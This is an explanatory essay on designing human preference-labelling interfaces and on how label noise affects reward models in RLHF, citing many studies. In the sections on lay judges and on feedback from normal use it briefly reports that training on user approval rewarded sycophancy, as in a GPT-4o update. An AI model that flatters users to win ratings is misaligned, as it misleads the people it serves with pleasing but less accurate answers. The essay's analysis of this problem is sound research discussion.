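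The case for lay judges also has limits. Users can like responses in the moment that don't serve them well, as OpenAI found with its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. A crowd's size doesn't give its judgments authority, either. Coyne argues that annotators must be a representative sample and that the developer must agree to be bound by their judgments. Visitors to a public voting site are self-selected, and paid crowdworkers usually follow a client's instructions, so neither group meets both conditions.

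Coyne advises asking about different qualities separately and choosing suitable judges for each. For the warfarin answers, physicians could check the bleeding warning and patients could say which answer they would be able to follow. The developer would still have to decide how to weigh clarity against accuracy when one answer is clearer and the other is more accurate. With a single A-or-B click, each judge makes that decision alone, and the label doesn't record how they made it.

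## How the interface changes who answers and how well

A developer could ask each judge which warfarin answer is correct, which is easier to follow, and why. The developer would learn more than from a single click, but on a website where people respond voluntarily, each extra question makes more of them leave. Lambert calls the design of these interfaces "more of an art than a science" because few people have studied how small changes affect judges' responses. Several of the experiments below used related tasks, such as commenting on software, so they are only a rough guide to comparisons of chatbot answers.

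### From visitors to usable labels

Suppose a chatbot company shows two answers side by side to $V$ visitors. A share $s$ of them respond, each respondent gives $k$ labels, and the error rate is $e$. A label is worth $(1-2e)^2$ of a perfect one when the two sides are evenly matched and errors are independent, so the usable information, counted in perfect labels, is

$$I = V \cdot s \cdot k \cdot (1-2e)^2$$

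The table compares three designs with 1,000 visitors and one label per respondent. The response and error rates are invented.

| Design | Share who respond | Labels | Error rate | Equivalent in perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One click | 20% | 200 | 35% | 18.0 |
| Click and short reason | 6% | 60 | 20% | 21.6 |
| Long form | 2% | 20 | 10% | 12.8 |

Asking for a short reason comes out slightly ahead, even though it loses 70% of the people who would have clicked. The lead would disappear if 5% of visitors gave a reason instead of 6%. The long form has so few respondents that even if they never made a mistake, their 20 labels would be worth less than the 60 labels with reasons.

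A reason field can lower the error rate by making people think harder or by driving careless people away, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose the 200 people who click include 60 careful ones with an error rate of 20% and 140 hasty ones with an error rate of about 41%, for an average of 35%. If the field only drives away the hasty people, the developer gets 21.6 perfect labels' worth of information. Keeping everyone and giving the careful people's labels more weight would yield 25.7, because the hasty labels still contain a little information. The developer could save the click first and then ask for a reason. This would keep the labels of people who leave at that point, and a written reason would suggest that the person was careful. If writing a reason makes people think harder, they should also be able to change their choice afterwards.

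The formula also leaves out any link between people's opinions and their willingness to respond. Suppose 48% of visitors prefer the new version of a chatbot, and 30% of those visitors respond, compared with 20% of those who prefer the old version. The new version then gets 58% of the votes, a shared error of ten points that stays the same however many people visit. A developer can look for this error by asking a small random sample of visitors and following up until nearly all of them have responded.

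Other effects are harder to put in a formula. A pop-up form may annoy customers, and somebody has to read the reasons. A good reason, such as "answer A omits the bleeding warning", can also be much more useful than the label attached to it.

### Sign-in, rewards and hidden tests

Requiring people to sign in reduces the number who respond, but it lets the developer follow one person across many labels. If sign-in halved both the careful and the hasty group in the example above, the remaining labels would be equivalent to about 12.9 perfect ones even with ideal weights, so each person would have to give 1.4 labels on average to match the 18 from the open page. Learning who is careful takes even more labels, because a careful person gets about eight of ten test pairs right and a hasty one about six, which is too close to separate them reliably. Sign-in therefore suits a site with regular visitors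 better than one where most people vote once, unless the main worry is hostile voting.

Workers on paid platforms already have accounts, so checks are easier to add. For *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026), researchers recruited Prolific workers with a 100% approval rate and at least 1,000 earlier submissions. Workers had to pass a quiz defining the qualities they would judge, and the interface made them rate every turn of a dialogue before rating the whole. A batch of 20 dialogues took around 40 minutes and paid £6. The researchers also mixed in hidden tests with expert-verified answers and excluded workers who agreed with the experts less than 30% of the time. That threshold would be far too low for an A-or-B choice, where guessing gives 50% agreement.

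How people are paid affects how they answer. Payment per label encourages speed. A bonus for matching the majority encourages people to guess what others will say, which could reinforce errors the crowd already shares. In *SP-Rank*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026) avoided this by paying a 50-cent bonus to workers who could correctly recall one of their own earlier answers. This rewards attention without favouring any particular opinion.

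Encouragement may also keep volunteers going. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beauty in the Eye of AI*, collected 64,222 labels from 25 people, or roughly 2,570 each. Participants saw eight drawings of the same network and clicked a heart on the one they liked most, which took 9.6 seconds on average. The site showed them progress messages, such as how many other users they had overtaken. The researchers used only this interface, so it isn't clear how much the messages contributed. A high $k$ reduces chance error, but a developer who wants to know what the public likes would still have the tastes of only 25 people.

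### Comparing two answers, rating one, or choosing among eight

A rating is a score for a single answer. Rating is often quicker than comparing because the judge reads only one answer, but a thumbs-up can mean "good enough" to one person and "excellent" to another. A comparison avoids this ambiguity. Developers can also convert ratings into preference pairs. In a common method that Lambert describes, they pair the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

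Ratings are most useful when there are many candidates. A developer who generates 40 answers to one prompt could form 780 different pairs, and many of these would compare two poor answers. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, therefore recommend using ratings first, to identify roughly which candidates are good, and comparisons later, to rank the good ones. Their method did better in simulations than the few existing alternatives. It helps little when a chatbot produces only two answers, because there is nothing to narrow down.

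Choosing one item from a larger set produces several comparisons at once. When a participant in the study by Zhang and colleagues picked one drawing out of eight, the click implied seven preferences, at about 1.4 seconds per preference. These seven are less useful than seven separate labels, because one careless click makes all of them unreliable and doesn't show how the participant would rank the seven rejected drawings. The format also requires options that people can take in at a glance, so it suits drawings better than long answers about warfarin, since few people would read eight of those.

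### Ties and strength of preference

When a screen has no tie button, people who can't tell the answers apart have to guess. If judges see a real difference in half of 100 pairs, label 90% of those correctly and guess on the rest, their overall error rate is 30%, and their 100 labels contain as much information as 16 perfect ones. If a tie button let them skip the pairs they would have guessed on, the remaining 50 labels would contain as much information as 32 perfect ones, twice as much from half as many labels. This assumes that the new version's lead is the same on both halves and that people use the button honestly, though some will use it to avoid reading.

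An interface should have separate buttons for "equally good" and "I can't tell". Two correct warnings about warfarin may be equally good, which is useful for a reward model to learn. If a visitor can't tell which answer is better because they don't know whether ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, their response doesn't show how the answers compare, and the developer could send that pair to a pharmacist. Many disagreements between judges come from options that hardly differ. In the network-drawing study, two people chose the same drawing 38% of the time, but this rose to 51% when the researchers counted nearly identical drawings as the same.

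Finer scales let people record how much better one answer is. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) compared an A-or-B choice, a five-point scale and a system in which judges record support, opposition and hesitation separately. Agreement was 17.9% higher under the third system than with the A-or-B choice and 9.7% higher than with the five-point scale. Judges also worked 15.7% faster under it than with the A-or-B choice, even though they had to record more.

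These results are weak evidence because each format had only five judges, so one unusually careful or quick person could account for much of the difference. Agreement is also measured differently in each format. Two people who record 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale nearly agree, while an A-or-B choice counts any difference as complete disagreement. A better test would have a larger group of judges use every format in random order, then compare their accuracy in each format on pairs with known answers.

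### Answers that change on a second asking

A rating scale always produces a number, even when the person has no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for signs of this in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers, and some happened to score the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. Their scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these repeats. One person scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.

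In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. On three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. But the percentage could depend heavily on how the researchers chose the three pairs, and some raters may have seen a difference in meaning that the researchers didn't.

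Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish several causes of score changes that can't be identified from the scores alone. The person may have no opinion, may form one on the spot from whatever stands out, or may have misread the task. The researchers sorted 44 large score changes in PRISM, all on identical exchanges, and attributed 57% to having no opinion and 32% to opinions formed on the spot. They relied on their own reading of each exchange to sort the cases. The percentages don't describe ratings in general because the researchers selected cases where the scores differed.

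Removing the most inconsistent judges from PluriHarms flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the judges rated harm about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Personal characteristics such as demographics and ideology hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer couldn't use a questionnaire to screen out inconsistent judges in advance.

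Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency pushes harm ratings in one direction rather than averaging out. They may be right, but the scale could produce part of the pattern. Someone who rates almost everything between 90 and 100 has little room to vary and will look consistent, while someone who uses the middle of the scale can easily move 15 points. Filtering out inconsistent raters would then favour people who find most things harmful, whether or not they judge better. The researchers acknowledge that the effect on reward models is still unknown. A developer who wants to filter should first check that the consistent raters are also more accurate on items with known answers.

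Both datasets contain ratings, but people may well be more consistent when choosing between two concrete answers. The simplest way to check is to repeat a few pairs later in the session with the sides swapped. On value-laden questions, a person who picks a different answer the second time may be undecided, and a "no preference" button would record this more accurately than a forced choice.

### Reasons, categories and criteria

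Adding helpful features to a screen one at a time may work better than adding them all at once. Haug, Benke and Maedche, in *Aligning Crowdworker Perspectives and Feedback Outcomes in Crowd-Feedback System Design*, asked 210 people on Prolific to comment on a mock hotel-booking website. Each person used one of seven versions of a feedback panel. The basic version had a plain text box. Five others each added one feature:

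- a scenario that described why the user was booking a hotel;
- speech input;
- markers that tied a comment to a place on the page;
- suggested categories such as layout and colour;
- star ratings, which also required the categories.

The seventh version had all five features. Other workers with design skills then rated the comments.

The comments from the full version were the least helpful and the shortest on average. People who used it told interviewers they had spent time figuring out the panel and had overlooked some of its features. People who used the version with categories wrote the most comments per person and said the categories gave them ideas about what to look at. Markers produced the most specific comments.

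Most of these differences could be due to chance. With about 30 people per version, the overall statistical test found no significant effect, and only ease of use and specificity differed significantly in the follow-up tests. The study also concerned written feedback on software, and participants were paid to spend at least ten minutes on it. It therefore can't show how many volunteers a crowded screen would drive away, which is probably the larger risk on a public website. The results do give a reason to distrust what people say they want. Participants who had all five features ranked the scenario most important, yet the version with only a scenario had among the fewest comments per person.

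After a visitor chooses between two answers in a preference comparison, the interface could show buttons for the reason, such as "more accurate", "easier to follow" and "better tone". Clicking a button takes less effort than writing a sentence. The developer also learns which quality decided the vote, and can send votes for accuracy to a pharmacist for checking while accepting votes for tone as they are. But people may pick a reason because it sounds respectable. Someone who liked a warm answer about ibuprofen may click "more accurate" because the answer sounded confident.

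A more demanding design asks judges to rate separate qualities before making an overall choice. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a screen on which judges score each answer for factual grounding, safety and format before comparing the answers side by side. This order makes it harder to overlook a false claim. It also draws attention to the qualities the developer listed, so a judge may give less weight to an unlisted quality, such as whether a frightened patient would understand a warning. A developer who wants to know what people prefer unprompted should therefore ask for the overall choice first.

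### Four ways for designers to spend ten minutes

The closest real counterpart to the invented funnel is an experiment at Apple, reported in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025). In it, 21 professional designers judged web pages generated by a language model. Each designer spent ten and a half minutes with each of four interfaces, in random order. In the ranking interface, they picked the better of two pages. In the other three, they wrote comments on one page, drew boxes on it and added a note to each, or fixed the page themselves in design software.

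The researchers turned the designers' comments, sketches and direct edits into preference pairs. For comments and sketches, a language model revised the page according to the designer's notes, and the revised page counted as better than the original. For direct edits, the designer's version counted as better. Six members of the research team then picked one page from each pair they saw, without knowing which was supposed to be better.

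Their agreement with the designers gives a rough value for each pair. As with the HealthBench physicians, if both groups err independently and at the same rate, the value follows from the share of pairs on which they agree, $a$:

$$(1-2e)^2 = 2a - 1$$

The last two columns of the table use this formula and don't come from the study.

| Interface | Pages or pairs judged | Agreement | Value of each | Equivalent in perfect labels |
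|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | 49.2% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Comments | 152 | 57.3% | 0.15 | 22 |
| Sketches with notes | 181 | 63.6% | 0.27 | 49 |
| Direct edits | 64 | 76.1% | 0.52 | 33 |

Sketches have the highest estimated total value, since there were nearly three times as many of them as direct edits and each was about half as valuable. There were more than 16 times as many rankings as edits, but agreement on the rankings was no better than chance. Wu and colleagues also trained models on each kind of feedback, and the one trained on sketches did best overall, which is consistent with the estimate.

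The estimate for the rankings is very uncertain. The researchers made 695 picks, or about 174 per interface if they divided them evenly, so each agreement figure has a standard error of almost four percentage points. If the true agreement on rankings were 55%, the 1,063 rankings would be worth about 106 perfect labels and would come first by a wide margin. A fast interface can collect so many labels that even a little information in each one adds up, and a quality check of this size can easily miss that information.

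The interfaces also produced different kinds of pairs. Both pages in the ranking interface had passed an automatic quality filter that kept the best 8 of every 32, so many pairs were close. When a designer edits a page, other people can easily see that the new version is better. The high agreement on edits is therefore partly due to easier pairs, and doesn't show that designers judge more accurately when they edit. Edits may still have an advantage for training, because each pair isolates a specific fault and its correction.

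The same approach could work for medical answers. If a pharmacist adds a missing bleeding warning to answer A, the original and corrected versions differ only in that important detail. If the pharmacist just clicks on answer B, the preference could reflect its warning, its length or its tone. Correcting an answer takes longer than clicking, so it makes the most sense where the expert is confident about what is wrong and a click would be ambiguous.

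### Feedback from normal use

People also reveal preferences while using a product for their own purposes. They click thumbs up or thumbs down, ask for another answer, copy a paragraph or edit it. A programmer may accept one suggested function in a code editor and reject another. None of this requires a separate task, so $V$ and $k$ can be very large, but each signal has its own problems.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't compare responses, but Lambert mentions a training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, that can use them directly. The harder problem is that most users never rate responses. If delighted and angry users do so more than others, the ratings overrepresent strong reactions. Training on the ratings also rewards flattery if users give a thumbs-up when the chatbot agrees with them, as appears to have happened in the GPT-4o update.

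An accepted code suggestion is a more practical judgement because the programmer has to use the code. But people accept code that looks plausible and find the fault later, or accept a poor suggestion because fixing it is quicker than writing from scratch. The model's developer could wait to see whether the code passes its tests and is still there a day later, which would lower the error rate without asking the programmer anything. Waiting helps less with an answer about warfarin, because the user may never find out that the advice was wrong or may not come back to report it.

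An edit is more specific. Much like the designers' corrections, it yields a pair in which the user's version is better than the model's for that user. But an edit may reflect facts that were missing from the prompt. If someone changes "Dear Ms Smith" to "Dear Anna" in a letter, a reward model shouldn't learn that first names are better.

Even the speed of a reply can affect which answer people choose. Lambert notes that users may think a model less intelligent if it answers too quickly. If a comparison screen displays each answer as the model writes it, the votes will partly measure speed. The developer can prevent this by holding back both answers until both are complete, though people then have to wait.

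In normal use, the person who judges an answer is also the person who asked for it. Lambert, crediting the researcher John Schulman, asks whether these should be different people, because someone who wrote a prompt may favour the answer that agrees with them. A developer could use a separate task to show a few hundred of the same answer pairs to people who didn't write the prompts, then compare the two groups' choices.

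### Asking people what others will choose

Asking judges to predict other people's answers can sometimes reveal that the majority is wrong. Suppose 60% of judges prefer A, a warm but incorrect answer about warfarin, and 40% prefer B. When asked what share of people will choose A, they guess 75% on average. B is therefore more popular than they predicted, at 40% instead of 25%. This can happen because judges who know about the bleeding risk choose B but expect most others to be fooled, while judges who don't know about it see no reason anyone would choose B. A rule called surprisingly popular voting picks the answer that is more popular than predicted, which here is B.

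Hosseini and colleagues tested this idea on 1,152 Mechanical Turk workers, who ranked countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by auction price. The workers used nine question formats, with and without predictions. The table shows how well the combined answers recovered the true order of five items, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Votes alone were combined by a standard points system.

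| What each worker gave | Votes alone | Votes and predictions |
|---|---|---|
| First choice, and a guess at others' first choice | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| First choice, and a guess at others' full ranking | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Top two, and a guess at others' top two | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| Full ranking, and a guess at others' full ranking | 0.07 | 0.83 |

Having people choose their top two and guess others' top two gave most of the benefit of two full rankings with much less work, which makes it attractive for volunteers. But the format most like a preference comparison, with one choice and one guess, gave the smallest improvement.

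The votes alone did very badly, even on countries, which left a lot of room for improvement. The questions also had factual answers, and none involved text from an AI system. The method works only if a minority know the answer and also know that others don't. Pharmacists plausibly meet both conditions on the warfarin question. For a bedtime story, an unexpectedly popular answer is just one whose popularity people underestimated, which is no reason to treat it as correct. A developer could test the method cheaply by adding one prediction question to pairs that experts have already judged.

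### Aids that inform and aids that steer

An interface can also give lay judges some of the knowledge they lack. It might show a page from a drug reference, split an answer into separate claims, or display a critique written by an AI system. These aids differ in how much of the judgement they leave to the person.

Judges can check an answer against sources shown in the interface. The interface in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* shows judges reference notes found by a search, so that they don't rely on intuition. It also shows an analysis of what the user wanted, written by the model being trained. If the model has misunderstood the question, its answer and its analysis will probably contain the same misunderstanding, and a judge who trusts the analysis will find the answer appropriate.

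Splitting an answer into a list of claims makes it easier to check, because the judge can look up one statement at a time. This helps more with catching false statements than omissions. If an answer leaves out a bleeding risk, its list of claims will leave it out too. An AI critique could point out the missing warning, but it also gives the judge an opinion before they have formed their own.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how strongly AI suggestions influence people. They asked 410 crowdworkers to mark which themes appeared in excerpts from community discussions. Some workers saw no suggestions, some saw a list of themes suggested by a language model, with or without a note that it came from AI, and some saw the suggested themes already highlighted.

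The suggestions didn't save time. In the main dataset, workers took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. Workers with suggestions felt more confident, and they followed the suggestions so often that the overall distribution of labels changed significantly. Both groups failed the comprehension checks at similar rates, so a buyer would not have noticed the change from such checks.

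When Schroeder and colleagues graded language models against labels people had made with AI suggestions, the models' scores rose significantly. A developer who validates an AI judge against such labels could therefore be measuring how persuasive the suggestions are. The themes being labeled were open to interpretation, so the experiment can't show whether the assisted labels were worse. People may resist a suggestion more when they are comparing two answers on a subject they know.

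Judges who follow the same aid make the same mistakes, even if the aid is accurate. Suppose lay judges are right 70% of the time on their own, and an AI critique is right 85% of the time. Always following the critique makes each label more accurate, but it can make a majority vote less accurate. A majority of nine unaided judges is right 90% of the time if their mistakes are independent, while nine judges who follow the same critique are still right only 85% of the time. The aid therefore helps a developer who buys one label per pair but harms one who relies on a panel of nine. A reward model trained on the aided labels may also learn the critique's mistakes as if they were human preferences.

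Before using an aid such as a critique widely, a developer can test whether judges defer to it. On pairs with known answers, some judges should see a correct critique, some a deliberately wrong one, and some none. If judges who see the wrong critique are far less accurate than those who see none, they are deferring to it. Recording each judge's choice before and after the aid appears would also show which labels it changed.

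### One screen for experts and lay users

Guidance that helps lay judges may hinder experts. Haug and colleagues cite an earlier finding that suggested categories improved the quality of novices' design feedback. Wu and colleagues cite two attempts to have professional designers follow a fixed set of criteria, both of which produced a lot of disagreement. They suspect that the format reduced the designers' knowledge to coarse labels and gave them no way to propose a better solution. Because these findings come from different studies with different tasks, they support trying separate interfaces for lay judges and experts more than they support any particular design.

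A medical chatbot could show every visitor the same choice between two answers, with an "I can't tell" button. After responding, lay users could say which answer they would be able to follow, while people who report clinical training could mark a wrong sentence and correct it. The developer would have to verify that training before giving these users' labels extra weight, because anyone can claim to have it.

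The funnel suggests that such a screen won't collect much expert data from a general audience. If 2% of 1,000 visitors are clinicians and 20% of them respond, the developer gets four expert labels, equivalent to about 2.6 error-free ones if clinicians err 10% of the time. These labels are most useful as a warning. If three of the four clinicians mark the same sentence as dangerous in an answer that most lay users preferred, the developer knows which pairs to send to paid experts for checking.

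## What training on more labels, or on cleaner ones, has shown

Experiments on reward models give developers more reason to check labels than to buy more unchecked ones. In one experiment, labels from annotators who could search the web and consult AI tools improved a reward model eight times as much as labels from the same people when they saw only the conversation and the two answers. There is much less evidence on expertise. None of the experiments below trained matching reward models on expert and lay labels of the same pairs, so they can't show whether a physician's label is worth its higher price in training.

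### How developers chose their judges

OpenAI closely supervised the paid labellers for its 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts. For InstructGPT, its 2022 model for following instructions, it also screened applicants. Anthropic filtered the crowdworkers for its early preference data only lightly, hoping that diverse data would be as cost-effective as heavier validation. Meta chose volume for Llama 2 in 2023, training its reward models on 2.9 million examples. Lambert notes that Meta collected its preferences in 14 stages, which lets a developer see whether each batch helps before buying the next. He thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on preference data that never reaches a final model.

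Two newer datasets reuse existing judgements. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on 155,577 votes from Arena's visitors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after checks by people and language models. The agreement figures below for the three oldest datasets come from *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024).

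| Dataset | Size | Judges and checks | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries | 64,000 pairs | Paid labellers under close supervision | 76% with the recorded preferences |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | – | Paid labellers; OpenAI generally rejected applicants below 75% agreement with its researchers | 72.6% between labellers |
| Anthropic, HH-RLHF | About 160,000 pairs | Lightly filtered crowdworkers | 63% between researchers and crowdworkers |
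| Meta, Llama 2 | 2.9 million examples | Collection in 14 stages | – |
| MultiPref | 10,461 pairs | Two crowdworkers and two screened experts per pair | 49.9% between experts, with ties as a third option |
| Arena sample | 155,577 votes | Unpaid visitors, one vote per pair | – |
| Skywork's SynPref-40M | 40 million pairs, 26 million kept | Existing public labels; people checked a small part and models the rest | – |

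The low figure for Anthropic's crowd is hard to interpret, because it measures how often crowdworkers agreed with researchers, while the InstructGPT figure measures how often labellers agreed with one another. If everyone in a comparison errs independently and at the same rate, an InstructGPT label is worth 0.45 of a perfect one and an Anthropic label 0.26. But if Anthropic's researchers were always right, its crowdworkers were 63% accurate, and each of their labels is worth 0.07 of a perfect one. One InstructGPT label could therefore be worth between 1.7 and 6.7 Anthropic labels.

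Anthropic's judges may also have had pairs that were harder to judge. Both answers in a pair came from related models, and Shen and colleagues found many more near-identical pairs in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset, than in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. Meta found that people agree less when two answers are closer in quality, so OpenAI's labellers, who agreed with each other 72.6% of the time on their own pairs, might have agreed far less often on Anthropic's.

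To find out what the labels contribute, researchers have to change the labels and keep everything else the same. Comparing InstructGPT, Claude and Llama 2 doesn't show which approach worked better, because these chatbots also differ in their base models, prompts, answer pairs and training methods. Public reward models are no easier to compare. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 highest-ranked models on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, shared a base model or had very similar training data. Models with higher RewardBench scores also didn't reliably do better on other tests.

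### More labels from the same source

OpenAI estimated that, for its summaries, doubling the number of labels raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, up to around 65,000 examples. At $1.43 per lay label, the price used in the $1,000 example, going from 32,000 to 64,000 labels would cost about $46,000, and each further doubling would cost twice as much as the last. The true gain is probably somewhat larger than 1.1 points, because the test labels contain mistakes too. If both sides err equally often, 76% agreement implies that 14% of the test labels are wrong, and a measured gain of 1.1 points then corresponds to a true gain of about 1.5.

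Shen and colleagues trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on growing samples from four public datasets. More data improved results on held-out pairs from the same dataset, though larger models gained less from each doubling. On RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, extra data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. The subject of the data mattered more than the amount. Models trained on 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, outscored models trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. This was presumably on the safety questions, since HH-RLHF did best on reasoning at every size.

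Liu and colleagues found a similar plateau at a much larger scale, but only for unchecked data. They started with a reward model trained on a small, filtered dataset. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs didn't raise its score, but adding checked pairs kept raising it. With about 290,000 checked pairs, their eight-billion-parameter model overtook the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. A developer whose results have stopped improving should check a sample of its data before concluding that more won't help.

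The plateau may also depend on the kind of question. Liu and colleagues cite work from the same year in which more data improved reward models on objective questions but not on subjective ones. One possible reason is that more checked answers about medicines add facts, while more opinions about bedtime stories only give a slightly more precise estimate of how tastes divide.

### What random mistakes do to the scores

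Researchers can simulate careless judges by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a known share of pairs. Shen and colleagues swapped 30% of the pairs in each of four datasets and trained reward models on them from four base models. In 13 of the 16 combinations of dataset and base model, the reward model kept at least 90% of its original accuracy. Shen and colleagues concluded that all four datasets were extremely robust to noise.

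That conclusion is too generous, because a model that guesses is right half the time. Suppose a reward model is 70% accurate with the original labels. If it keeps 95% of that accuracy, it falls to 66.5% and loses about a sixth of its lead over guessing. In the worst combination, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF kept only 78.9% of its accuracy. A model that started at 70% would then fall to 55% and lose three quarters of its lead.

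Accuracy also doesn't measure how random label flips change the size of a reward model's scores. Like judges' random errors, the flips shrink the margin by which an answer's share of the labels exceeds 50%. With 30% of labels flipped, 40% of that margin remains. The table shows the score gaps a reward model would learn from unlimited data, with and without these flips.

| Chance that a judge prefers B | Score gap | Chance after flips | Score gap after flips |
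|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 54% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 66% | 0.66 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 69.6% | 0.83 |

B still scores higher in every row, so an accuracy test would show no damage. But no gap can now exceed 0.85, however bad the other answer is. A clumsy answer that loses 90% of the time and a dangerous one that loses 99% of the time therefore get nearly the same penalty, and distinguishing them would take about 27 times as many labels as before. Shen and colleagues saw this compression in their models, whose predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as they flipped more labels.

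The compression matters when a developer uses the scores to train a chatbot, because the chatbot's reward is usually the score minus a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. When the gaps between scores are smaller, the same penalty keeps the chatbot closer to that behaviour. The developer can reduce the penalty, but that doesn't restore the distinction between a clumsy answer and a dangerous one.

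Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, measured errors in the scores themselves and found that noise can do considerable harm. They flipped labels in three datasets and compared ordinary training with a method that filters out suspect labels. The method estimates what share of the labels is wrong and excludes roughly that share during training, removing labels that clash with the model's predictions for similar prompts and answers. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the test labels that each model's scores explained.

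| Dataset | Ordinary training, 20% flipped | Filtering, 20% flipped | Filtering, 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Filtering also improved the chatbots that Pan and colleagues trained with these reward models, but by less. On HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, an AI judge gave a seven-billion-parameter model a safety score of 0.727 with ordinary training and 0.745 with filtering.

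Flipping labels at random shows the effect of careless judging, but not of errors that many judges share. Filtering labels by similarity could make shared errors worse. If most lay judges prefer warm answers about ibuprofen to ones that warn of bleeding, the few labels that favour the warning will conflict with those for similar prompts, and the filter will remove them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may struggle when errors look like a consistent pattern.

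### Whether 39% of HH-RLHF is wrong

The same paper estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF are noisy. If that were the error rate, each label would be worth about 5% of a perfect one. But the figure probably reflects the detection method more than the quality of the crowdworkers' labels.

Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, an open-source program that looks for likely labeling errors. It trains a classifier on one part of the data and uses it to predict the labels in the rest. Cleanlab flags a label when the classifier assigns a high enough probability to a different one.

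| Dataset | Source of the labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP, pairs of Reddit replies | People | 47.8% |

The three datasets with few flags contain a rating for each answer, whereas HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two answers won. Pan and colleagues' reward models score one answer at a time, and the 321,600 samples they count for HH-RLHF are about twice its number of pairs, so they probably labelled each winner as good and each loser as bad. If both answers in a pair warned correctly about warfarin, they would then get opposite labels. A classifier given only the losing answer could reasonably predict that it is good, and Cleanlab would flag the label even though the judge made no mistake.

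The result for SHP fits this explanation. If 47.8% of its labels were wrong, it would take 500 of them to equal one perfect label, and the dataset would be almost worthless. But a classifier that can hardly tell winners from losers without seeing both responses would contradict nearly half the labels even if they were all correct.

Even a program that compared both answers could flag a minority opinion as an error. If 40% of readers prefer the less popular of two bedtime stories, a good classifier will still predict the majority's choice, and deleting the labels that disagree would train the reward model to predict that everyone prefers the same story. When the developer wants to know a community's views, Coyne recommends recording the share of people on each side.

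Wang and colleagues made a better estimate of the label error rate in HH-RLHF because they worked with pairs. They trained ten reward models on the full dataset, each in a different random order, and averaged the score gap between the preferred and the rejected answer. For about 25% of pairs, the models on average scored the rejected answer higher, even though they had trained on those labels. This is close to the 24.5% error rate implied by the 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers if both groups erred equally often.

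The two estimates could still be wrong in either direction. Ten models trained on the same labels all learn the errors those labels share, so they can't detect those errors. They also favour majority opinions over minority ones. And many pairs have no clear winner. When a user asked for help with a running routine, one answer asked what kind of running they had in mind and the other asked what kind of programme they wanted. The average gap between the two answers was 0.003, and labelling either one as better would not have been a mistake.

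### Removing or reversing suspect labels

Wang and colleagues sorted the training data by the average gap and trained a new reward model on each tenth to see what the suspect pairs contribute. On a separate validation set, models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing, and models trained on the next two were right about half the time. The remaining six tenths were useful for training. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths made those pairs useful too.

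This doesn't prove that the original labels were wrong. The ten models had learned what most labels had in common, so reversing the exceptions makes the data more uniform. A reward model will then predict the majority's choices better, whether the minority was careless or had different tastes. GPT-4 was a partly independent check, and it agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs with the largest positive gaps but only 16.4% of the 500 with the most negative ones. However, language models can share a crowd's preferences, as Jha found with MultiPref, so GPT-4's judgments are weaker evidence than a check by people who know the subject.

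The pairs with the largest gaps weren't the best training data either. In one such pair, a user asked for a singer's home address, and one response refused while the other supplied it. Reward models quickly fitted such pairs almost perfectly, and Wang and colleagues believe the models learned superficial patterns. It helped to use label smoothing, which replaces certainty about the judge's choice with a probability such as 90%. If a buyer knows that a pool of judges is wrong 10% of the time, 90% is also the accurate probability.

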